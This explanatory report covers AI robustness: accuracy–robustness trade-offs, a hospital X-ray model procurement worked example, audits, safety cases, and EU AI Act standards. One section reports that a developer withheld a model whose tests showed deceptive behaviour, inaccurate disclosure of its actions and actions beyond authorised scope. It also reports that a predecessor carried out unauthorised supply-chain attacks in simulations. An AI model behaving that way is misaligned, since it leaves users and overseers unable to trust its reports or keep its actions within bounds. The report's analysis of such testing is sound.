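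Now take the patients whose strong sign conflicts with their weak measurements. Without an attack, these are almost entirely the 5% for whom the strong sign is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them, so it has to follow the weak measurements in at least four-fifths of such conflicts. Under attack, the 95% of patients whose strong sign is *right* show the same conflict, and following the weak measurements now gives the wrong diagnosis. The classifier is right about at most a fifth of them, which is 19% of all patients. In general, if p is the reliability of the strong sign and δ the ordinary error rate,

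robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the strong sign is 95% accurate with or without the attack. In this dataset, a classifier can therefore gain the last few points of ordinary accuracy only by losing nearly all its robustness, and more data wouldn't help.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image datasets aren't like this. In the invented dataset the classes overlap, and the attacker can move a measurement by the whole distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues measured how close images of different classes come in four real datasets, using the largest change to any colour value on a scale from 0 to 1:

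| Dataset | Usual limit on attacks | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the attack limit, which is enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist. If different classes are at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each image to the class with the nearest member. An image altered by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

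But building this classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class. Yang and colleagues found that the networks they trained still lost accuracy, which they attribute to poor generalisation. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood their attack on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. On SVHN, it raised one robust network's accuracy on unaltered images from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network trained with dropout reached 96.66% on unaltered images, so some of the accuracy loss remained.

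Robustness may also require more training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes classification problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and a learner can find a perfectly accurate one, but argues that the same data may not be enough to learn the robust one. Yang and colleagues are therefore probably right that nothing in these benchmarks makes the trade-off inevitable, but a buyer can only choose among models that have already been trained. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) still calls the trade-off typical, and the defended models on RobustBench show it.

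The accuracy a model loses when it is made more robust also depends on the data used to measure it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) explains that measuring accuracy on a fixed dataset rewards a model for using shortcuts that fail elsewhere. An eye classifier that ignores the date printed on one hospital's photographs may do worse on that hospital's data and better everywhere else. The paper recommends relying on features that cause the outcome, but developers would first have to identify them.

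### Ignoring changes that matter

Stability is also harmful when it preserves mistakes. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) notes that if a model is right less than half the time, making it more robust lowers its accuracy on altered inputs. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers is right on 40% of difficult photographs, and altering a photograph is as likely to flip a right answer as a wrong one. If 60% of its answers stay the same, it is right on 48% of the altered photographs. If 90% stay the same, it is right on only 42%.

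A model can also be so stable that it misses real changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits until people read them differently, while keeping every change within a limit that robust models are meant to withstand. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people then judged the results.

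They tested a model with a certified accuracy of at least 87% when each pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits altered by the program, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on 63%, and on the digits altered by hand it agreed with them on 12%. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it rested on the assumption that changes within the limit never alter which digit an image shows.

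An undefended model agreed with people on 51% of the digits that they read differently after the program altered them, while five robust models agreed on 8% to 27%. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models to withstand larger and larger changes, the models missed more of the changes that altered which digit people saw.

These results complicate Yang and colleagues' reply. With changes limited to 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues' program altered how people read 21% of the digits, even though the smallest distance of 0.737 between MNIST classes suggests that a classifier could safely ignore changes of that size. Both findings can hold because MNIST contains only neatly centred and straightened digits, and the altered ones aren't among them. The gap between classes in the dataset may therefore not exist among all the images a model could receive.

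A limit of 0.4 is very large, and MNIST is a simple dataset. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only dataset on which models withstood large changes. They expect the same problem wherever small objects matter, because a change that hides a small object can be as small as harmless noise. Shifting and rotating the training images reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that designing a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as the classification task.

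Small objects matter in photographs of the retina. A spot of bleeding that covers 3 by 3 pixels and darkens each of their 27 colour values by 40 grey levels has an L2 size of √27 × 40, or about 208 levels, and the certificate calculated earlier for randomised smoothing covers changes of up to 297. If the smoothed classifier answers "no referral needed" for a healthy eye with that certificate, it will give the same answer if that spot is added to the photograph. The clinic should therefore also test the classifier on pairs of photographs that differ only in a small lesion, and count how often the answer changes when it should.

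## How does a robustness result become a decision that a model suits a task?

Imagine a group of hospitals that takes about 10,000 chest X-rays a year at night, when no radiologist is on site. About 1,000 of these patients have pneumonia. Junior doctors read the images and miss 9% of them. The group is considering software for this first reading and has tested two models, on its usual scanner and on the other scanners it owns:

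| | Patients with pneumonia missed on the usual scanner | Missed on other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 15% |
| Model B | 6% | 8% |

B is more robust to a change of scanner, because it loses 2 points and A loses 11, but A is better on the usual scanner. If s is the share of patients whose images come from other scanners, the overall miss rates, weighted by condition as for the pedestrian detector in two towns, are:

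A: 4% + 11% × s

B: 6% + 2% × s

The rates are equal when s is 2/9, so A misses fewer patients when other scanners supply less than about 22% of the images, and B misses fewer when they supply more. Other scanners supply 40% of this group's images, so A would miss 8.4% of patients and B would miss 6.8%. The group still has to decide whether 6.8% is good enough, whether it believes the figure, and what should happen to the patients B misses.

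### The task

Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to start with a clearly defined claim rather than whichever test is available. To define the claim, the group first has to write down the task. Here the software would read adults' X-rays taken at night at any of the group's sites, and patients whose images it cleared would go home without a doctor looking at the images.

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) separates the user's task from the "target task" that an AI system does to support it. For example, a doctor's task may be to decide who needs treatment tonight, while the model's is to find pneumonia in an image. The model can find pneumonia well without helping the doctor decide, as when its results arrive after the patient has left.

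The description of the task also determines which share of images to use in the calculation. The miss rate covers only patients with pneumonia, so s has to be the share of those patients who are imaged on other scanners. If staff use portable scanners for people too ill to stand, other scanners might supply 40% of all images but 55% of the images that show pneumonia. With s at 55%, B would miss 7.1% of pneumonia cases and A about 10%.

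### What may change, and who might attack

Next, the group lists the changes it can foresee. According to Tamponi and colleagues, which changes matter depends on the use case, the data and the type of model. Engineers also have older methods for this step, and Dong and colleagues mention a proposal to combine two of them, hazard and operability studies and fault trees. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a system part by part and asks what would happen if each part delivered too much, too little, too late or nothing. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome, such as a patient with pneumonia going home, and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

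The group doesn't have to make the model withstand everything on the list. It can also exclude a condition from the model's use or deal with it outside the model:

| Foreseeable change | The group's response |
|---|---|
| The image comes from another scanner | Test the model on every type of scanner it owns |
| A scanner's maker updates its image processing | Retest before installing the update |
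| The patient is a child | Exclude children, and have a doctor read their images |
| The supplier updates the model | Require notice in the contract, and retest |
| An attacker disables the hospital's network | Make sure that doctors can still read images without the software |

The last row is there because an attacker who wanted money from a hospital would more likely lock its computers than alter the pixels of an X-ray. The group would learn little about that threat from a test of robust accuracy.

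One row covers dependencies outside the group's control. Two practitioners in Owotogbe and colleagues' study pointed out that systems increasingly depend on outside models, data and cloud services. The researchers added a requirement that auditors identify these dependencies and state how limited access to them restricts what they can conclude.

### Setting the acceptance criterion

The group can derive a maximum miss rate from the harm it is willing to tolerate:

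maximum miss rate = tolerable serious harms per year / (patients with pneumonia per year × chance that a miss causes serious harm)

If one miss in ten causes serious harm, and the group decides to accept at most seven such harms a year, the limit on the miss rate is 7 / (1,000 × 0.1), or 7%. A exceeds it at 8.4% and B meets it at 6.8%. Doctors can check the one-in-ten estimate against old records, but the maximum of seven harms is a value judgement that no robustness test can supply.

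The group should also compare the model with what it would replace. The junior doctors miss 9% of patients, so either model would be an improvement. If the doctors missed only 5%, a model that missed 7% would meet the limit but make care worse, unless it had another benefit, such as giving results hours earlier. The right limit is therefore usually the lower of the existing limit and the doctors' miss rate.

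A manager who preferred A could look at the results first and then argue for the criterion "no worse than today", which A would meet. So the group should choose its criterion before anyone sees the results.

The comparison with the doctors also has to cover the same conditions. If they miss 8% of patients on the usual scanner and 10.5% on the others, their average is 9% when the others account for 40% of patients. A is much better than the doctors on the usual scanner and clearly worse on the others. The group could therefore use A only on the usual scanner and leave the other images to the doctors, for a miss rate of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10.5 = 6.6%. A fails as a replacement for the doctors everywhere but passes as a replacement on the usual scanner, and this arrangement misses slightly fewer patients than B would alone. Buying both models and using each where it is stronger would lower the rate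 to 5.6%, but would require two contracts and two sets of tests.

### Sending uncertain images to a radiologist

The choice changes again if the group pays a radiologist to be on call. Under the new rule, the radiologist reads every image that the model would clear with low confidence. The rule can only reduce the number of misses, because it doesn't affect the images that the model flags.

How much it helps depends on whether the model is unsure in the right places. Here A is unsure about most of the patients it would miss, and B about few of them. The radiologist finds pneumonia in 90% of the patients with the disease whose images arrive this way:

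| Per year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the model alone | 84 | 68 |
| Of these, sent to the radiologist | 60 | 20 |
| Found by the radiologist | 54 | 18 |
| Still missed | 30 (3.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
| All images sent to the radiologist | 1,860 | 470 |

Both models now meet the limit, and A is better, although it is less accurate and less robust when used alone. But A sends the radiologist four times as many images as B does, nearly all from healthy patients. If the radiologist has time for only 1,000 images and picks them at random, A's miss rate rises to 5.5% and B is better again.

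The rule also makes B's result easier to confirm. At a measured rate of 6.8%, the group would need more than 40,000 patients with pneumonia to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 7%, compared with about 320 at a measured rate of 5.0%.

These gains depend on two further behaviours that the group would have to test. First, the model's confidence has to stay low on difficult images from an unfamiliar scanner. If A became overconfident on the other scanners and sent the radiologist only 10 of its 84 missed patients, 75 would still be missed and A would fail. Second, the radiologist has to examine the images carefully. One practitioner in Owotogbe and colleagues' study warned against human review that becomes "rubber-stamping", and a radiologist who knows that the model rated "clear" as more likely may find fewer than 90% at four in the morning.

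The group chooses B with the radiologist on call, mainly because B, unlike A, still meets the limit on a night when the radiologist is ill.

### From tests to an audit

Before relying on these figures, the group may ask someone to audit them. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness audit as a structured assessment of whether the available evidence supports a robustness claim. A test is one piece of that evidence, and an auditor would also want to know who labelled the images, which version of the model the group tested, and which patients the test left out.

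An auditor's access limits what they can conclude. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters and computations. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. If B's supplier won't disclose the training data, the auditor can't rule out that it included some of the test images, and should say so in the audit report.

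Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed the research literature to find out what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale, and 81% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The 44th requirement, on outside dependencies, came from the practitioners' written comments, so nobody has rated it.

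The requirements make a useful checklist that covers, among other things, the scope of the claim, the quality of the test data, the independence of the auditor, records of failures, and what should trigger a new test. Practitioners agreed most often (88%) that robustness tools should work with the systems an organisation already runs. They also asked for proportionate requirements, and one cautioned against overburdening low-risk systems.

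The survey is weaker evidence than it looks from its numbers. Only 8.31% of the 1,720 people invited replied. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, about 80% had three years' experience or less in assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had taken part in such an audit or assessment. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit "should" check data quality, and the survey didn't ask them to choose between requirements when time is short. The literature search required words such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it could have missed technical papers without them. The consulting firm Deloitte helped fund the work, though the researchers state that it had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

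Most importantly, nobody has yet used the requirements in a real audit. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having several auditors assess the same system to see whether they reach similar conclusions. Until someone does that, the list shows what practitioners consider relevant, but not whether following it leads to better decisions.

### How well does the group know its model?

Steinmetz and colleagues, who work mostly at two American national laboratories, offer a simpler summary for users. Their model scores an AI system from 1 to 4 on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For bias and robustness, the levels are:

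| Level | What the developer has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not measured or considered bias and robustness |
| 2 | Identified the major sources of bias, and measured at least one kind of bias and one form of robustness |
| 3 | Systematically measured several relevant kinds of both for the target task, and told users about known biases and when they should and shouldn't use the system |
| 4 | Comprehensively measured all known relevant kinds of both, and estimated how much error the known sources of bias cause |

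A system reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. Steinmetz and colleagues rated PhaseNet, a neural network that detects seismic waves from earthquakes, at level 1 for use on Italian data. Its performance was well known, with a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05, and researchers had identified and measured some of its biases, but nobody had estimated its robustness. They rated ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, at level 2 for answering questions about nuclear science, because researchers had studied its bias and robustness only on other subjects.

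The levels describe how well people know a system's weaknesses, not how serious those weaknesses are. Models A and B could both reach level 3 if the hospital group tested them on every scanner and told its doctors the results, even though A misses 15% of patients on some scanners. Still, a low level is a good reason not to go further. At level 1, the group wouldn't have the second column of its table and would probably choose A.

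The scores also depend on the judgement of the expert who assigns them. Steinmetz and colleagues justify ChatGPT's level 2 partly by its seventh place in the LMSYS arena. The arena ranks models by people's votes for the answer they prefer, which does not measure robustness to any stated change.

### Arguing from the evidence to a claim

Engineers who build railways or aircraft often set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, with its evidence and known doubts, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument concerns safety, they usually call it a safety case. At the top is the claim that matters to the people deciding, for example that it is acceptably safe to use model B for the first reading of adult chest X-rays at night in this hospital group. Below it are the sub-claims that together have to establish it:

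| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| B alone misses at most 7% of patients with pneumonia on the group's mix of scanners | Test on every type of scanner | Few patients came from the smallest site |
| The radiologist finds at least 85% of the patients with pneumonia whose images B sends | Trial on night shifts | The radiologists knew they were in a trial |
| Doctors can take over when the software fails | Unannounced drill | Doctors may lose practice over time |
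| The group will notice if conditions change | Monthly report on scanners and referrals | Nobody has tested the alarm |

The robustness score supports the first sub-claim. It can't directly support the top claim, because the model could get the same score even if the radiologist never answered the phone. If any of the four sub-claims fails, so does the argument for the top claim, however good the score is.

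In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adapt this approach to machine learning. Their method, developed at the University of York, combines reusable patterns for safety cases with a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to the machine learning component of an emergency braking system for pedestrians. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, so a robustness score would be a small part of the total. The developers also have to work within the safety engineering of the whole vehicle, because the model's safety requirements depend on what the rest of the car does.

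People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may overlook evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby's framework in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) addresses this by requiring them to search for *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt the argument, and record how they dealt with each one. Confidence in the case should then depend on the number and severity of the potential defeaters they considered and resolved. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that they can also write counter-cases, which argue that the claim is false.

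*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a new test in which B misses 12% of patients. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the specialists who labelled the test images had already seen B's answers, the 6.8% might still be right, but the group would have less reason to believe it.

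Some doubts remain after all this work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses several kinds, which at the hospital group might be:

- *Deductiveness doubt*: the sub-claims may not add up to the top claim. For example, none of the four covers patients whose images are too poor to read.
- *Evidential doubt*: the test may have included too few patients from one site.
- *Interior doubt*: a step may be logically valid but not hold in this setting. An argument that uses the radiologists' daytime accuracy may be wrong about the night.
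- *Contextual doubt*: the surroundings may change in ways the group can't control, for example when a new respiratory virus spreads.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls turning doubts into a single number for confidence a research topic. In many cases, engineers instead reduce the doubts until they judge them insignificant, and describe their confidence as "adequate". Two engineers may disagree about what is adequate, so the group should ask someone with no stake in the purchase to review the case.

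### Conditions of use

The group approves B only for adults, at night, on the scanners it has tested, and with a radiologist on call. Each condition supports part of the argument for approval, so if the group drops one to save money, the argument no longer justifies using B under the others.

A fallback needs as much thought as the model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, points out that stopping isn't always safe, such as when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. A hospital can't stop either, because patients keep arriving. If the software fails at two in the morning, someone who can read an X-ray has to be in the building, so replacing the junior doctors entirely would remove the fallback.

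The group also has to decide when to retest. Practitioners in Owotogbe and colleagues' study suggested retesting on a schedule, after particular events and after incidents, though one of them thought that retesting after every minor change would go too far. The group can use its own figures to decide which changes are big enough:

- Other scanners supply more than 45% of the images that show pneumonia. Without the radiologist, B reaches the 7% limit at 50%.
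- The supplier, or the maker of a scanner, changes its software.
- The share of images that B sends to the radiologist moves well away from the 4.7% in the test. A fall to 2% could mean that B has become overconfident.
- A patient whom B cleared comes to serious harm.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5, each applying to a specified system, task and setting. T0 means that nobody has substantiated any claim of trustworthiness, while T5 requires the system to remain trustworthy as it undergoes properly controlled changes. Even an excellent test result at the time of purchase would therefore not be enough for T5.

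### When test results count against release

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In the tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

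The model had improved in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", in which an AI stops before finishing a task. But it could carry on without asking permission and use outside tools even when that was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. A buyer who looked only at how often the model completed its tasks would have seen an improvement.

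In assurance-case terms, the sub-claim that the model stays within its authorised scope had failed, and better performance elsewhere couldn't make up for that. This was also a robustness failure, at least in a broad sense, because users need a model to stay within its limits even when a task becomes difficult.

OpenAI compared the new model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as the hospital group compared its models with junior doctors. But GPT-6 Astra is a complicated baseline. OpenAI had described it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both findings can be right, since a model may respect its limits better on most tasks and worse on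 one kind, a difference that a single verdict on scope hides.

None of the three press reports gives figures for the bar or the model's results, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI set the bar in advance. Still, the decision went against the company's commercial interest in an October launch, which makes it stronger evidence that the tests mattered than a favourable result would have been.

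OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which became available on 17 November 2026, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. These are conditions of use, like the hospital's radiologist, but they address a different problem from the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A filter can stop a user who asks for something dangerous, but it does less when the request is harmless and the model exceeds its instructions. Monitoring could help in that case if someone can step in before the harm happens.

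### Who bears the errors?

Every acceptance criterion determines which people are affected by errors. Used alone, B misses 68 patients a year and raises 900 false alarms. The group could make it more cautious, so that it misses 50 and raises 1,500. That would mean 18 fewer misses and 600 more false alarms, or about 33 more false alarms for each miss avoided. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely when a false alarm takes ten minutes of a doctor's time and a miss can be fatal.

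But false alarms and missed cases affect different people. The doctors who check false alarms notice them the same night and complain to the supplier. A patient whom the model missed may go to a different hospital a week later, and the supplier may never hear about it. A supplier that responds to complaints will therefore tend to make its model less cautious than patients would want.

Steinmetz and colleagues say that the tolerance for errors depends on the user and the task, and that in high-stakes settings a user might accept more false alarms to avoid a single miss. That works when users suffer from their own mistakes, but in a hospital the user is a doctor and a miss harms the patient.

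An average can also shift errors from one group of patients to another. Take a second hospital group where only 10% of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia are X-rayed on other scanners, all of them at small rural sites:

| Patients missed per year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 patients at the main hospital | 36 | 54 |
| 100 patients at rural sites | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 51 | 62 |

A misses 11 fewer patients overall and easily meets the 7% limit, but it misses nearly twice as many rural patients as B. If the rural doctors miss 10.5%, as in the first group, A would also leave rural patients worse off than they are now. The second group could prevent this by requiring the model to do at least as well as the doctors at every site, which would rule A out at the rural sites. The group could then use A at the main hospital and B elsewhere, and would miss 44 patients in total.

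Owotogbe and colleagues' requirements would give rural patients a say. One is that auditors involve people exposed to robustness failures, and another is that they prioritize those people partly by how exposed they are. The second received the least support of all 43 rated requirements, with 72% agreement, and one practitioner argued that audit conclusions should still be based on evidence. Patients can have a say while conclusions stay based on evidence if they help decide before the test what miss rate is acceptable and have no influence on the rate the testers then measure.

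## What do law and standards accept as evidence of robustness?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems for recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Software that decides who sees an eye specialist is a medical device, so the eye classifier would normally count as high-risk, and a supplier selling it in the EU would have to meet this requirement.

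### An "appropriate level" of robustness

Article 15 of the Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that it achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintains it throughout its life. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Recital 75, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds unexpected situations to this list and suggests that a system could "safely interrupt its operation" when an anomaly occurs or when it operates outside its predetermined limits.

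Tamponi and colleagues point out that these provisions give no parameters, metrics or thresholds. According to the Act, benchmarks and measurement methods are still lacking, and the European Commission is to encourage their development. A supplier cannot tell from Article 15 whether a sensitivity of 86% in a dim room is enough, or even whether it has to test the classifier there.

Other articles leave the supplier less freedom. Article 9 requires it to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose. The supplier chooses these itself, but must do so before testing. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must give the levels of accuracy and robustness that the supplier has tested, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If poor light is one of those circumstances, the clinic should be able to read about it in the instructions.

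A classifier that rejects photographs too dark to grade follows the suggestion in recital 75. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, goes further in a guide for suppliers, saying that a system must be able to stop in a controlled way if nobody can adequately guarantee its robustness. The clinic must still care for the patients whose photographs the classifier rejects, and the guide gives responsibilities to the organisation that uses a system as well as to its supplier.

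The robustness duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Legal 500 explains that a system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A private clinic could buy a classifier in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15, because the supplier first sold that model in 2027.

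### The presumption of conformity

The Act relies on standards to supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

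A supplier can show that it followed a standard, and an authority that doubts the system then has to explain what is wrong with it. If no standard exists, or the supplier chooses other methods, the supplier has to argue from scratch that its choice of metric, cameras and threshold is appropriate, and an authority may disagree.

The presumption determines who has to prove what, but it adds no evidence about how a particular classifier behaves. Suppose a future standard requires suppliers to list the foreseeable lighting conditions, test the classifier in each one and meet a threshold that they justify in writing. A supplier could comply with a sensitivity threshold of 75%. Its classifier would benefit from the presumption even if it missed a quarter of the diseased eyes in the dim room, and the clinic, which needs a sensitivity of 85%, would have no reason to trust it there. The Act allows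 for this kind of gap in Article 82, under which authorities can order a supplier to address a risk from a system that complies with all the requirements.

### A robustness standard that has barely begun

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the Act's duties. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to save time. If the consultation on a draft has a positive outcome, the organisations skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version. Suppliers may therefore have to use a first edition that has known faults.

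So far this has produced one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems, the procedures and records by which a company controls its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Commission has since published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. A supplier that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires such a system, but not with Article 15, and its classifier could still fail in dim rooms even if its records are excellent.

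The planned robustness standard has a new number. In December 2025, AESIA expected a draft called prEN 18229-2 to be the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, that number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. In *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body DIN lists robustness as a new project, Part 5, and accuracy as Part 4, both with a starting date of 4 August 2026. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency, so a supplier looking for the robustness standard could easily order the wrong document.

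| Subject | Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, with a presumption for Article 17 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229, Part 4 | Project began in August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229, Part 5 | Project began in August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Measuring the accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |

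The quality management standard went out for consultation in late 2025 and reached the Official Journal a little under a year later. At that pace, the robustness draft would have to be ready for consultation around the end of 2026 to help suppliers facing the December 2027 deadline. The Omnibus set dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready, so some suppliers may have to show an "appropriate level" of robustness without a robustness standard to follow.

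Whoever writes the standard will largely decide what "appropriate" means, and outsiders can see little of that work. According to the European Ombudsman, one complainant asked the Commission for the committee experts' affiliations and a working group's minutes. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness. Tamponi and colleagues add that copyright restricts access to the finished texts, so a patient group may have to pay to read the rules behind a claim of compliance.

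### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have got further with a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview of existing methods. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a technical report in December 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Technical reports provide information but set no requirements. Part 1 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove mathematically how a network behaves when an input changes slightly.

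Part 3 covers statistical methods, which sample a much wider range of conditions but prove less about each one. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists it as a draft, and the December 2025 text from ISO (2025) sets out what a supplier would do:

1. At the start of the project, describe the changes the network should withstand, including their kind and intensity.
2. Set a threshold for each and justify it in writing. A supplier that can't do this yet may wait until it has measured the network's ordinary performance.
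3. Test each change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations.
4. Check the thresholds again if the network moves to hardware or software that calculates differently.
5. Once the network is in use, regularly collect new data and apply the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

In the eye clinic's first test, the classifier failed only with the old camera in the dim room, which shows why the combinations in step 3 matter.

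The draft repeats ISO's definition of robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, but makes it more practical by separating conditions inside and outside the intended domain. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise and borrowed English words are inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A developer can test Austrian speakers to show users how the system would perform for them, without promising that it will work. If the developer expected equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the speakers are men, the draft also treats any change in performance as a robustness concern, even though no individual voice is unusual.

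Like Article 15, the draft sets no universal pass mark, but it requires the supplier to give reasons for the one it picks. A buyer can then challenge those reasons. The clinic could compare a supplier's argument for 75% with its own argument for 85%.

### Changing one word in twenty

AESIA's guide isn't legally binding, but it gives suppliers guidance until the standards are available. In one example, a system that detects false reports, AESIA wants small variations in the text to leave the answer unchanged, so that a single keyword can't cause a mistake. It considers labelling a true report as false the worst mistake, because nobody will then deal with the report properly.

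The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports from the verification data. For each report, a program creates new versions by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a large general list of Spanish words. If the system's answer often changes across these versions, the system probably depends too much on individual words.

The test takes few resources to run, and it's good at finding words whose *removal* changes the answer. Suppose the system rates a report as true only if it contains the word "police". Each word has a 5% chance of being changed, so about five of every 100 versions will lack "police" and expose the problem.

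It is much worse at finding words that change the answer when added. Suppose the system labels any report that mentions "insurance" as false, and the program draws its new words from a list of 10,000. Only about one version in 1,000 will gain that word. If the tester makes 100 versions of each of 100 true reports that lack the word, it will appear in about ten of the 10,000 texts. The system could get all ten wrong and still keep its answer on 99.9% of the versions, yet it would reject every genuine victim who mentions insurance. A tester can fix this by deliberately adding words they suspect will change the answer.

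The result should also give separate figures for true and false reports. If rewording makes the system reject 6% of the true reports it had accepted but never changes its answer on a false one, the average of the two rates is 3%, which understates the effect on true reports.

Random substitution doesn't show how well the system handles the ways people actually differ. A frightened witness, a teenager and someone who learned Spanish last year may describe the same robbery in quite different words, but those differences don't come from replacing "wallet" with a word from a list. The test also doesn't measure resistance to a liar who keeps rewriting a report until the system accepts it. As with any rewording, a change such as removing "not" may alter the correct answer.

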